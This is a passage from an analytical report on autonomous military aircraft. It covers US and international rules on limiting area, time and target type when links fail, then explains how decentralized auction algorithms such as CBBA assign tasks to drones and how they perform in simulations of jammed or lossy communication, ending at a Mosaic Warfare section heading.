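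The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline was September 3, but no new version seems to have appeared, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. In a June letter to the secretary about the risks of a rapid update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) described the existing procedures as ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and that people can terminate them. He asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision cut back testing or human judgment. Meanwhile, a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

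The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the link fails, however, only the limits on area, time and type of target still apply. For now this problem is partly hypothetical for the Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, since the service has said that people will authorize weapon release.

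Another gap is that the directive excludes unarmed aircraft. An aircraft that only takes pictures can still find a target and report it to a missile battery, and software may do most of the choosing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that regulators treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in itself. If the Pentagon adopted that proposal, the limits on area, time and type of target would have to cover the whole group of aircraft, not only the one that fires.

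### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a stricter position in May 2021. It asked states to adopt binding rules banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as a missile battery, and limiting duration, area and scale so that a person can exercise judgment about a specific attack. It also recommended using these weapons only where civilians are absent, and under human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation.

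The ICRC and the Pentagon therefore use almost the same bounds for different purposes. The Pentagon's directive requires area and time to match what the commander intends. The ICRC wants them tight enough for the commander to foresee what will happen, which limits what the commander may intend. The ICRC's condition on supervision is also much harder to meet when an aircraft is out of contact, because nobody can send it a command to deactivate. A radar-hunting weapon over an empty stretch of sea might meet all the ICRC's other conditions but not this one.

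Neither the ICRC's recommendations nor the results of the UN talks so far are binding. A group of government experts has met for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. In the group's 2023 report, states agreed by consensus that they should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage, as well as the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Each state can judge for itself when such limits are necessary. The group has since been negotiating a longer draft, which its chair calls a rolling text, ahead of a review conference in November 2026. Drafts from 2025 included similar limits on target type, duration and area. Because the group works by consensus, any state that wants looser wording can block agreement on a stricter text.

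### When circumstances change inside the bounds

An attack can satisfy limits on area, time and type of target and still be wrong, because the situation can change after the communications link fails. For example, a commander might send an armed aircraft to hunt for missile launchers in a valley for four hours, and the link might fail after twenty minutes. An hour later, the two governments at war might announce a ceasefire, or several hundred people fleeing a nearby town might stop for the night beside a launcher.

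The problem is legal as well as moral. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified, obliges attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. In this case the change is apparent to the commander, who cannot cancel the attack.

The longer an uncrewed aircraft is out of contact, the more likely it is that something will happen that would have made the commander call off the attack. If the chance is 1% in any hour, the risk is about 0.5% over half an hour and close to 9% over nine hours, the endurance that Harpy's manufacturer advertises for its newest version. Defenders of bounded autonomy can fairly compare short missions with older weapons, since a gunner cannot recall a shell and many cruise missiles fly for an hour or more toward coordinates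 chosen before launch. A cruise missile's planner also knows which building it will hit and can study the surroundings, whereas nobody has studied the surroundings of a launcher that the software has yet to find.

The directive helps somewhat, but mostly on a slower timescale. Before fielding, officials must verify that "a monitoring regime is in place" to identify changes in the operational environment that could contribute to failures. Such monitoring could lead a program office to withdraw a weapon from a region where refugees have begun to move, but it can't affect an aircraft already flying without a link. The duty to terminate doesn't solve the problem either, because the aircraft can still complete its engagement on time and inside its area after a ceasefire. Peace is arguably one of the "operational constraints" that the commander intended, but the software would need some way to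 detect it.

Designers can give the aircraft some ability to tell when it should call off an attack. It could use a camera to check for people near the launcher just before attacking, and abort if it finds any. This could protect the refugees, though a tent or cloud may hide them, but it wouldn't detect a ceasefire. A one-way cancel signal would handle both cases. The signal needs only a few authenticated characters, which a satellite or a powerful ground transmitter can repeat for hours, and it is much harder to block than a video link. But an enemy who jams everything would also block a cancel signal meant to protect the enemy's own troops or civilians, and the aircraft, having received no signal, would continue its attack.

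The alternative is to treat silence as refusal, so that the aircraft could attack only if it had received authorization within, say, the last ten minutes. That would account for almost every case in which circumstances had changed, but it would also let a single jammer keep the whole group from attacking, which these programs set out to prevent.

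## How aircraft divide tasks by bidding, and what the proofs guarantee

Limits on area, time and type of target apply to a whole group of aircraft, but they don't specify which aircraft goes where. Deciding this is called task allocation. An operator with a working link can do it from the ground. When the link fails, the aircraft have to decide among themselves, without sending two aircraft to one place or none to another. Aircraft in DARPA's CODE program allocated tasks among themselves in flight. Much of the research on this problem uses methods based on auctions.

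### Auctions with and without an auctioneer

In a central auction, one computer, on the ground or aboard one of the aircraft, acts as auctioneer. It announces a site to photograph, and each aircraft replies with a bid, a single number for how much the team would gain by sending it there. The auctioneer awards the site to the highest bidder, then announces the next one. A bid takes far less radio capacity than a full report of position, fuel and sensors, and each aircraft can compute its bid from information that no other aircraft has.

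However, every bid and award goes through the auctioneer, so an aircraft that cannot reach it, even through relays, cannot bid or receive an award. An enemy who jams or shoots down the auctioneer stops the allocation for all the aircraft.

Designers could instead have every aircraft run the same planning software on the same information, so that they all reach the same plan without bidding. But Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, point out that getting a team to agree on the situation first can take a lot of time and data. A jammed group has little time or capacity to send data.

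Awarding sites one at a time also ignores the benefit of grouping nearby sites, since visiting an airstrip takes less extra flying for an aircraft already going to the rail yard next to it. An auctioneer could accept bids on every combination of sites, but four sites make 15 combinations and 20 sites make more than a million.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which runs an auction without an auctioneer. Every aircraft keeps its own copy of the auction's results, and neighbors merge their copies by fixed rules. Each aircraft builds only one combination of sites, called its bundle, and bids separately on each site in it.

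The bids come from a score function, which here gives the value of an aircraft flying a particular path, meaning a list of sites in the order it will visit them. The aircraft's bid for a site is the site's marginal score:

marginal score = score of the path with the site inserted in the best position − score of the path without it

Each aircraft stores its path and its bundle, which lists the same sites in the order the aircraft claimed them. It also stores a winner list, which shows the aircraft currently holding each site, and a winning-bid list, which shows the bid that won it. Both lists can be out of date, so the aircraft keeps a time stamp for each of the others, recording how recent its latest news of that aircraft is, whether direct or relayed.

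The algorithm alternates between two phases. In the bundle-building phase, each aircraft computes the marginal score of every site not yet in its bundle and claims the highest-scoring site whose score beats the recorded winning bid. It writes its name and bid into the lists, recomputes the marginal scores for the longer path, and repeats until the bundle is full or no site is worth claiming.

In the consensus phase, each aircraft sends its lists to its neighbors. For every site, the receiver compares the sender's entry with its own and takes one of three actions. To update is to copy the sender's entry. To reset is to clear its own entry, which reopens the site for bidding. To leave is to keep its own entry as it was. The main cases are these:

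| Winner on the sender's list | Winner on the receiver's list | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Receiver | Updates if the sender's bid is higher, otherwise leaves |
| Sender | Nobody | Updates |
| Receiver | Sender | Resets |
| A third aircraft | Receiver | Updates if the sender's news of the third aircraft is newer and the bid is higher |
| A third aircraft | The same third aircraft | Updates if the sender's news is newer |
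| Nobody | Sender | Updates, which reopens the site |

The reset covers the unusual case in which each aircraft's list names the other as the winner. Neither aircraft is then going to the site, so both entries must be wrong.

When an aircraft loses a site to a higher bid, it removes that site from its bundle, along with every site it claimed afterward. It computed the later bids assuming it would also fly to the lost site, so they are no longer valid.

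### Three aircraft and four sites

Suppose three aircraft, A, B and C, share the bridge, rail yard, airstrip and river crossing from the earlier reconnaissance mission. A and C can communicate only through B. Each aircraft can take at most two sites. The table gives the points an aircraft earns for a site if it goes there first, which depend on its distance and its camera.

| | Bridge | Rail yard | Airstrip | River crossing |
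|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 18 | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |

An aircraft visits its higher-scoring site first, and the other one counts for half because the picture comes later.

In the first round, A claims the bridge at 20 and then the rail yard at 9, half of 18. B claims the same two sites at 18 and 7. C claims the river crossing at 18 and the airstrip at 7. Then they exchange lists. A's 20 beats B's 18 for the bridge, so B drops the bridge and also the rail yard. A's 9 beats B's 7 for the rail yard too, but B would have had to drop that site even if its 7 had been the highest bid, because without the bridge the rail yard is worth 14 to B, not 7.

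In the second round, B bids the full 14 for the rail yard. The airstrip would add only 6 to B's path, which doesn't beat C's bid of 7. A and C change nothing. When the aircraft share their lists again, A loses the rail yard to B, and B relays A's claim on the bridge to C and C's two claims to A. All three now hold the same lists.

In the third round, A finds no second site that it can win. Nothing changes, so the auction ends. A photographs the bridge, B the rail yard, and C the river crossing and then the airstrip, for a total of 20 + 14 + 18 + 7 = 59 points.

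The best possible allocation scores 61, with A at the rail yard, B at the bridge, and C's sites unchanged. A took the bridge because it scored two points more there than B would have, but that left B with the rail yard, where B scores four points fewer than A would.

### Why the aircraft reach agreement

Choi and colleagues proved that the aircraft always reach an allocation without conflicts, provided that the score function has diminishing marginal gains. This means that the gain from adding a site to a path never rises as the aircraft takes on more sites. The halving rule in the example has this property. For a team that exchanges messages in step over a network that stays connected and doesn't change, the proof also limits how long agreement takes:

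rounds ≤ min(number of sites, number of aircraft × sites per aircraft) × network diameter

The network diameter is the number of hops a message needs between the two aircraft farthest apart in the network. In the example it is 2, so the limit is 4 × 2 = 8 rounds. The aircraft agreed in two rounds and used a third to confirm.

The proof starts with the highest bid, A's 20 for the bridge. No other aircraft can bid more than 20 for any site, now or later, because marginal scores only fall as bundles fill. A therefore keeps the bridge, and its bid reaches every aircraft within two rounds. The same argument then applies to the highest bid still possible, C's 18 for the river crossing, followed by B's 14 for the rail yard and C's 7 for the airstrip. Settling each site takes at most the number of rounds a bid needs to cross the network, which gives the formula. The auction also ends in the same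 allocation as a simple central procedure that repeatedly awards the best remaining pairing of aircraft and site and then recomputes the scores.

The agreement can fail if one site makes another more valuable. Suppose pictures of both banks of a river are worth 25 points together, but each aircraft scores only 10 for the nearer bank alone and 6 for the farther one. A starts with the east bank at 10 and then bids 15 for the west. B starts with the west bank at 10 and then bids 15 for the east. Each aircraft loses the first site in its bundle to the other, so it has to drop both. In the second round, each starts with its farther bank at 6 and bids 19 for the nearer one, and both again lose their first site. In the third, each claims only its nearer bank, at 10, without conflict. In the fourth, each adds the other bank at 15, which repeats the first round's bids, so the auction never ends.

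*An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols (2014)* also found this failure, using a tool that searches for counterexamples to a claim about a system. Agreement failed only when marginal scores could rise and an aircraft that lost a site also released every site it had claimed after that one. The study also found that these auctions do not withstand an aircraft that deliberately keeps rebidding, which is a concern if an enemy can capture or imitate an aircraft.

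A common fix caps each bid at the lowest bid already in the bundle. In the river example, A could then bid only 10 for the west bank, which doesn't beat B's 10, and the auction would settle at once. But each aircraft would photograph one bank, for a total of 20 points, when a single aircraft photographing both could have earned 25. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies a similar adjustment, called bid warping, to satellites whose scores do not have diminishing gains. The algorithm's stopping condition could not be computed quickly enough for scheduling. A proof that an auction will end is therefore of limited use if the aircraft must act before then.

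The aircraft can agree even when they have different information. If A's map puts the bridge five kilometers from its true position, A's bid will be wrong, but the rules compare only bids and time stamps, so there will still be one winner, though it may be the wrong aircraft. Choi and colleagues present agreement despite different information as a main strength of the method, and for a jammed group it is.

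### Why the score is at least half the best

The other guarantee is that the allocation scores at least half as much as the best possible allocation. It requires that marginal gains diminish, that every aircraft has accurate information, and that adding a site to an aircraft's list never lowers the score. The argument is simplest when no aircraft has reached its limit on sites.

The best allocation gives the rail yard to A, while the auction gave it to B for a bid of 14. When B won it, A could gain only 9 from it. Gains only diminish as a path grows, so adding the rail yard to A's final path gains at most 9, which is less than B's bid. A losing bid never exceeds the winning one, so every site that the two allocations give to different aircraft likewise adds at most its winning bid. The winning bids add up to the auction's total, 59, so the best allocation cannot score more than 59 + 59 =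 118, and the auction reaches at least half of the best score.

Auctions usually do much better than this. The one in the example reached 59 of 61 points, or 97%, and Johnson and colleagues cite tests in which CBBA came within 93% of the best score. But the guarantee alone is weak. An allocation that left out the river crossing and otherwise matched the auction's would still satisfy it comfortably. That allocation would score 48 points, because the airstrip would then be C's first site and count in full.

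### One aircraft out of contact

Now suppose jamming breaks the link between B and C just after the auction. This causes a network partition, which splits the team into groups that can communicate internally but not with each other. The limit on the number of rounds no longer applies, since no number of hops connects the two groups. Liu and Zhang (2026) note in *CC-OPI* that the theory also allows changing networks, but only if the links that appear over some bounded period would together connect every aircraft.

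The partition does no harm until something changes, because all three aircraft hold the same lists and each flies to its own sites. Suppose a satellite then broadcasts a fifth site, a fuel depot, and the aircraft can receive the message but cannot reply. If an aircraft went there first, the depot would be worth 12 points to A, 10 to B and 16 to C.

With all three in contact, a fresh auction would leave A with the bridge, give B the rail yard and the airstrip, and give C the river crossing and the depot, for 66 points. During the partition, A and B hold their own auction. Each has room for one more site, and A takes the depot because its bid of 6 beats B's 5.

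C already has two sites. In the standard algorithm, it keeps them until it loses one to a higher bid or the software triggers a new plan. Johnson and colleagues added a feature, asynchronous replan, that lets one aircraft drop its whole bundle and start again when its own situation changes. If C does this, it claims the river crossing at 18 and then the depot at 8, because the airstrip would bring only 7. A and B cannot learn that C has dropped the airstrip. Their lists still name C as the airstrip's winner, with a bid neither can beat. So A and C both fly to the depot, and no aircraft photographs the airstrip.

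C's decision was right by its own score, but it hurt the team. If C had kept its old sites, the team would have visited each of the five places once. That would have been partly luck, because if C alone had received the broadcast, keeping its old sites would have meant missing the depot.

The designers could also tell each group to treat silent aircraft as lost and hold a new auction for all the sites. A and B would then visit the depot and the airstrip as well as the bridge and the rail yard, and C would fly to the river crossing and the depot. The table compares the three rules, counting each site once, at the higher score if two aircraft visit it. The last column shows what A and B would achieve if C had crashed when its link failed.

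| Rule during the partition | Visited twice | Missed | Points | Points if C has crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep their sites, and A adds the depot | None | None | 65 | 40 |
| The same, but C makes a new plan alone | Depot | Airstrip | 60 | 40 |
| Each group starts afresh without the other | Depot | None | 66 | 46 |

Starting afresh looks best here because the three aircraft together have room for six sites and there are only five. If they had room for exactly five, every site visited twice would mean another one missed. Duplication also does more harm in some missions than in others, since a second photograph of a depot wastes fuel, but a second missile fired at the same launcher leaves the group with one fewer missile for the next launcher.

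The result when contact returns depends on how far the aircraft have flown. Suppose C replanned alone, B and C regain contact before any aircraft reaches the depot, and the scores haven't changed. C's list has no winner for the airstrip, so B updates its own list, which reopens the site, and claims it with a bid of 6. B also records C's bid of 8 for the depot and passes it to A, which drops the depot. After two exchanges, the team has the 66-point allocation it would have reached without the jamming.

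If contact returns an hour later, the lists will agree just as quickly, but A and C may both have photographed the depot, and no aircraft may have enough fuel left to reach the airstrip. Reconnecting early can also waste effort. Liu and Zhang criticize standard methods because they settle such conflicts using only the current bids and ignore the distance already flown. For example, A might turn back one minute from the depot because C's higher bid has just arrived.

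### Working without a shared clock

The proof of the round limit assumes that all aircraft exchange messages in step, which is hard to arrange over a poor radio link. Johnson and colleagues, funded in part by the Air Force and Boeing, tried several ways to synchronize a team. With fixed rounds, aircraft sat idle if the rounds were too long, and some missed the exchange if they were too short. They also considered having each aircraft wait until it had heard from all the others, but rejected this because one dropped link could hold up the whole team.

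Their asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each aircraft build its bundle and merge lists on its own schedule. Each bid carries a timestamp, so an old bid that arrives late cannot overwrite a newer one. The rules also specify what the receiver should rebroadcast, and it sends nothing when a message contains nothing new. In one test with eight simulated aircraft and 35 tasks, the aircraft sent 956 messages in total, most of them within about a tenth of a second. When the team later received new tasks one at a time, each took about 50 messages.

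When new tasks arrived every 50 milliseconds, messages almost never stopped, so there was no point at which the whole team had finished. Johnson and colleagues therefore let each aircraft decide for itself when it has finished. If it has received nothing that affects its lists for longer than a set interval, it assumes that its own part of the allocation is very likely settled.

This works while the radio works, but a jammed aircraft also receives nothing. C in the example would mistake jamming for agreement unless its software separately checked that its neighbors were still transmitting. The effect of losing only some messages is better documented. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, cites earlier work in which lost messages caused ACBBA to duplicate task assignments or leave tasks unassigned.

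New tasks are difficult for these auctions even without jamming, because the aircraft may already have full bundles when a task appears. Buckman's 2018 thesis, *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks*, extends CBBA to fit a new task into an existing allocation using only local information. It includes a bidding procedure for aircraft already at capacity and a quick test for cases in which the team doesn't need to replan. Such a test would have suited C, which did the most damage by replanning when it could not tell the other aircraft.

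### An auction designed for partitions

Liu and Zhang assumed that the network may stay split for the whole mission. Their algorithm, CC-OPI, is for aircraft that deliver medicine and food after a disaster and can communicate only within a short range, such as 250 meters. The aircraft negotiate while they fly and replan only after events such as a finished task or a change in which aircraft are within range.

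Much of the design is meant to prevent conflicts. The score penalizes tasks far from an aircraft's fixed anchor point, so each aircraft tends to stay in its own region even when it cannot communicate with the others. An aircraft on its final approach to a task, or already working on it, locks the task so that a higher bid cannot take it away. Records of the tasks' status carry version numbers, which prevent outdated information from replacing new information. If a task's deadline is approaching and no aircraft seems to be attending to it, the task enters an emergency pool, and the software lifts the distance penalty so that an aircraft from another region can take it.

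In the example, the penalty would probably have kept A away from the depot if the depot lay in C's region. The emergency pool might have kept the airstrip from being missed, since B could have claimed it if its deadline was close and there was no sign that anyone had been there.

In Liu and Zhang's simulations with a 250-meter range, the aircraft completed about 80% of tasks. That was roughly seven percentage points more than with standard bidding rules and in-flight replanning, and 20 points more than with standard methods that plan everything before moving, but the aircraft sent more messages and wasted some travel. The results come from simulation only, and Liu and Zhang's proofs cover less than those for CBBA. Their proofs establish that the algorithm ends in finite time, that outdated information about finished tasks cannot cause a deadlock, and that aircraft won't keep passing tasks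 back and forth without limit, but they do not guarantee a minimum score.

In *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), each group of aircraft holds a copy of a shared task board, in a data format that lets separate copies merge without conflict. A group that loses contact elects its own leader, so every group has one, as in a central auction. However, two groups can still choose the same depot while they are apart.

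### What the score function decides

Both of CBBA's guarantees are about the score, so they are only as useful to a commander as the score function is accurate. Even a simple limit on the number of sites per aircraft can favor one aim over another. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) tested ACBBA with ten targets and perfect communication, and found that raising the limit from one target per robot to twelve cut the team's total effort by 19.0% but increased the time until the last robot finished by 45.6%. Two other methods showed the same pattern. A commander would therefore want a high limit when fuel is short and a low one when all the pictures are needed by a deadline.

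Bids can also fail to reflect the team's goal. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compared CBBA with an auction in which robots bid on groups of neighboring tasks. When the goal was to keep the whole team's travel short, the group auction came 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the best result. CBBA's bids reflected what each robot gained from each task, but not how well the robots' routes fit together.

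The allocation in the example with three aircraft depends on the half credit for a second site. If a developer had set that credit at 90% instead, A would bid 16.2 for the rail yard as its second site and beat B's 14, and C would bid 12.6 for the airstrip and beat B's 12. A and C would take two sites each and B would take none, for a total of 66.8 points, the best possible score under the 90% formula.

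With 50%, three aircraft cross defended territory and the pictures come sooner, while with 90% only two cross and B stays in reserve. A commander might reasonably want either, depending on how many aircraft the mission can lose and still succeed, and how soon someone needs the pictures. Diminishing marginal gains hold under both settings, so the proofs apply equally to both and don't help choose between them.

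## Simulations of task allocation over unreliable links

Interference often blocks only some messages, which leaves the aircraft between full contact and a partition. Researchers study this case by simulating the same missions at many rates of message loss and comparing how far the aircraft travel, how often two of them visit the same place and how many messages they send.

### Models of message loss

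Most of these simulations use one or more of three models of message loss. One, the Bernoulli model, gives every message the same chance of being lost, regardless of whether the previous message arrived. Another, the Rayleigh fading model, increases the chance of loss with the distance between the two aircraft and uses random variation to represent signals reflecting off objects on the way.

The Gilbert-Elliott model represents interference that comes in bursts. Each link switches between a good state and a bad one. If g is the chance that a good link is still good at the next check, and b the chance that a bad link is still bad, then over a long period

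share of time in the bad state = (1 − g) ÷ (2 − g − b)

average length of an outage = 1 ÷ (1 − b) checks

A loss rate means little without the length of the outages. With g and b both at 0.1, the link is bad half the time and an outage lasts 1.1 checks on average. With both at 0.9, the link is also bad half the time, but an average outage lasts ten checks. Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues (2020) simulated both settings with one check a second in *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication*. Their aircraft flew 6 units a second over a map 100 units wide, so an aircraft could cross more than half the map during a ten-second outage without news from the neighbor on that link.

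### Two rankings that disagree

Nayak and colleagues, funded by the Air Force, compared five task allocation methods on missions with a median of seven aircraft and 22 targets, using 50 random layouts for each condition. They measured the longest distance any one aircraft flew, as a proxy for mission time, and the most messages any one aircraft sent.

Three of the methods were auctions. ACBBA is the asynchronous version of CBBA, and CBAA is a simpler related method in which each aircraft bids for one site at a time. In PI (performance impact), an aircraft that loses a site keeps the ones it claimed afterward. In HIPC (hybrid information and plan consensus), each aircraft works out a plan for the whole team and then bids only on its own part. In the fifth method, DHBA, each aircraft separately runs the Hungarian method, a standard procedure for matching aircraft to sites one to one.

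When the aircraft knew the targets in advance, ACBBA generally gave the shortest mission. PI sent fewer messages over good links with bursts of loss, and over poor links both PI and HIPC sent fewer messages but led to longer flights. When the aircraft first had to search for the targets, they still flew the shortest distances with ACBBA over good links, but CBAA was generally better over poor ones. The software discarded each aircraft's list of future sites whenever a new target turned up, so planning far ahead probably gained little.

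*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* ran a similar test on a larger scale in 2026, with four robots, ten known targets and 500 layouts. It covered perfect links and 24 degraded conditions, with loss rates up to 70% in the Bernoulli and Gilbert-Elliott models. It replaced DHBA with DMCHBA, a Hungarian method that can give each robot several sites. It also added DGA, a genetic algorithm in which each robot holds a collection of plans for the whole team, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and keeps the best.

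The table gives averages over the 24 degraded conditions, except for the last column, which comes from a separate test in which the robots stood still and tried to agree on a complete plan.

| Method | Longest route (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Messages per step of travel | Lasting agreements in 100 tries at 50% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.5 | 67.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 100 |
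| HIPC | 25.1 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 100 |
| CBAA | 26.0 | 96.4 | 5.2 | Not tested |
| ACBBA | 26.9 | 95.7 | 3.7 | 9 |
| PI | 29.1 | 105.9 | 2.5 | 3 |

DGA had the shortest longest route in 18 of the 24 conditions, HIPC in four and DMCHBA in two. With Bernoulli loss at 40%, DGA's longest route was 24.4 steps, 11% more than with perfect links. HIPC degraded least as links got worse and came closest to the leaders at the highest loss rates. HIPC had the lowest total travel in 15 conditions and DGA in nine. DMCHBA did much worse on total travel, partly because it had no separate setting for it, unlike HIPC, PI and DGA.

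ACBBA, which usually won in 2020, came fifth of six on the longest route. The benchmark study attributes the difference to its wider choice of methods and its different simulator. The wider choice cannot fully explain the difference, because the order also changed among the four methods that both studies tested, with HIPC now first, followed by CBAA, ACBBA and PI.

One likely cause is how often the aircraft sent their bids. In the simulations by Nayak and colleagues, every aircraft ran its algorithm and sent its bids ten times a second. If each message independently has a 50% chance of being lost, a neighbor has about a 0.1% chance of missing ten in a row, so almost every claim got through within a second. In the 2026 simulator, robots replanned only in response to events, and the auction methods sent only the entries that had changed, so one lost message could leave a neighbor with an outdated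 claim for much longer.

Evidence from auctions with a central auctioneer supports this explanation. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compared six such auctions under Bernoulli and Gilbert-Elliott loss. Auctions that performed similarly over perfect links got worse in different ways as the links failed. Having the auctioneer re-announce earlier winners in later rounds was an easy way to improve multi-round auctions. The G-Prim auction and its repeated version did relatively well over poor links.

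Another group's results agree with part of the 2026 ranking. Cao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors*, tested six methods with lost packets, corrupted bits and delays. According to the 2026 benchmark, they also found that DGA was strongest on the longest route and that CBBA and HIPC often reached agreement with less communication and computing. None of these comparisons includes a neural network policy learned by trial and error, so they don't show where learned methods would rank.

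### Agreement, repeated visits and computing time

DGA did best on the longest-route measure even though its robots almost never agreed on a complete plan at 50% loss. A moving robot needs only a sensible next target and can correct its plan later. This disagreement led to 1.4 repeated visits per ten-target mission, the same as for HIPC and fewer than DMCHBA's 1.7. PI's robots made 3.4 with the settings for total travel. One or two repeated visits in ten may be acceptable when photographing targets, but not when firing missiles at them.

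The perfect agreement scores of HIPC and DMCHBA should be discounted somewhat. In the test with stationary robots, each robot knew every target and every other robot's starting position exactly. DMCHBA's robots solved the same problem separately and sent no messages about it, so message loss could not affect their agreement. HIPC's robots also used this shared information to predict one another's plans, but a jammed team may not have it.

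DGA also needs far more computing. Over a ten-target mission with perfect links, the four robots together used 9.6 seconds of processor time with DGA and 0.025 seconds with DMCHBA. The simulator did not make the robots wait while they calculated. DGA's longest route was on average 0.3 steps shorter, which saved about half a second of travel, but each robot's share of the computing was 2.4 seconds. If the robots had to stop to calculate, DMCHBA would finish sooner. Faster code, or calculating on the move, could preserve DGA's lead.

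### Settings chosen on a good link

Researchers usually choose an algorithm's settings on perfect links and keep them as the links get worse. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* tested this practice on 300 layouts, with perfect links and with 25% Bernoulli loss. With perfect links, ACBBA's total travel was lowest, at 65.6 steps, when each robot could claim up to twelve targets. With 25% loss, the same setting needed about 108 steps, while a limit of two targets needed about 94. Keeping the setting chosen on perfect links increased total travel by 14.4% for ACBBA and 7.2% for PI.

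With long lists, a lost message can leave several outdated claims unresolved. HIPC's robots work out much of the division of targets themselves, yet they still did best with long lists. The penalty applies to total travel. For the longest route, a limit of one target was best for all three methods with or without loss, so poor tuning of the limit does not obviously explain why the 2020 and 2026 rankings disagree.

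### When almost nothing gets through

Bidding stops being worthwhile below a certain link quality. Bapat, Bora and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication*, simulated five aircraft and 10 to 60 targets with message delivery rates far below 1%. They compared a fixed division of the work, which needs no messages, against ACBBA and three other methods. In the fixed division, every aircraft calculates the same tour through all the targets, cuts it into five pieces of similar length and takes the piece that matches its number. When it finishes, it works through the other pieces in case the aircraft assigned to them did not survive, skipping any targets reported done.

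With more than 30 targets, aircraft using the fixed division generally visited all of them sooner than aircraft using the bidding methods, under every model of message loss. Aircraft that start near each other calculate nearly the same bids, so without messages they visit the same targets one after another, as if the team were a single aircraft. Bidding aircraft also tend to leave isolated targets until last. With fewer targets or slightly better links, bidding was faster, because the fixed division ignores where the aircraft start and may send one across the whole map to reach its first target.

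The fixed division's advantage also depended on how mission completion was defined. If the mission ended only when at least one aircraft knew that every target was done, the fixed division was seldom best. It would suit a commander who needs the targets visited by a deadline better than one who is waiting for confirmation.

A designer could load both methods and have the software switch from bidding to the fixed division as the link fails. The aircraft would then have to switch at about the same time, but with a bad link they may not all detect the failure simultaneously.

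### Tests on real aircraft

Very little of this evidence comes from flight. Otte and colleagues ran their auctions in simulation and on AscTec Pelicans, which are small research quadrotors, but they covered the full range from perfect links to none only in simulation. The quadrotor tests therefore mainly show that such auctions can run on real hardware. The finding about which auction suits which loss rate depends much more on the simulation models.

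Researchers at MIT, where CBBA originated, also flew up to four aircraft outdoors with a planner that estimated network quality and adjusted its plans to the risk. The flights supported the approach but showed some of the difficulties of operating in uncontrolled surroundings. The 2026 benchmark uses driving and turning times from real robots but lists tests with physical teams as future work.

### What the simulations leave out

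The most important omission is a jammer that affects the whole team at once. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* gives each link its own state, even in the model with bursts. Four robots have 12 one-way links between them. If each link fails independently 30% of the time, all 12 fail together about five times in ten million, and a third robot can usually relay information. A jammer that covers the area 30% of the time causes the same average loss, but it cuts all 12 links at once.

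Bapat and colleagues simulated teams with no communication at all, which covers a jammer that never switches off, but they left steady changes in link quality over time to future research. The 2026 simulator also exempted collision-avoidance messages from communication failures, although a real jammer would block those too.

Wrong sensor data could hurt a team with good links more than one with bad links. The simulated robots know exactly where they and the targets are, and each crosses a target off its list when another robot reports being there. A robot with a false position, perhaps because of spoofing, could report being at a target that no robot has visited, and every robot that received the report would skip it.

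The robots also never crash or get shot down. This favors methods in which each robot plans for its teammates, because if robots were lost, the survivors could keep assigning targets to them. The fixed division was designed to handle such losses, but Bapat and colleagues kept the team at five aircraft and did not test this. They also assumed that every aircraft had enough fuel to visit every target. In all these missions the robots continue until they have visited everything, so lost messages make a mission longer but never leave it incomplete.

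Finally, the 2026 benchmark does not test the effect of choosing the wrong score, because its methods bid or plan by distance and it also ranks their routes by distance. A poor choice of score can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On the length of the longest route, the worst method in the benchmark was 19% behind the best. In the study of bundle lengths, HIPC's longest route became 67.6% longer, even with perfect links, when HIPC was set to minimize total travel but the commander wanted the earliest finish.

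## Mosaic Warfare in wargames and models

Auction algorithms divide tasks among an existing team. Mosaic Warfare, a concept from DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, would also use bidding to form the team. A commander would state a task, and software would assemble a force for it from whatever aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and missiles it could reach by radio. Supporters expect such a force to keep fighting after jamming has cut the usual chain of command. The evidence comes from wargames and models, most of which DARPA sponsored or helped run.

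### Tiles and puzzle pieces

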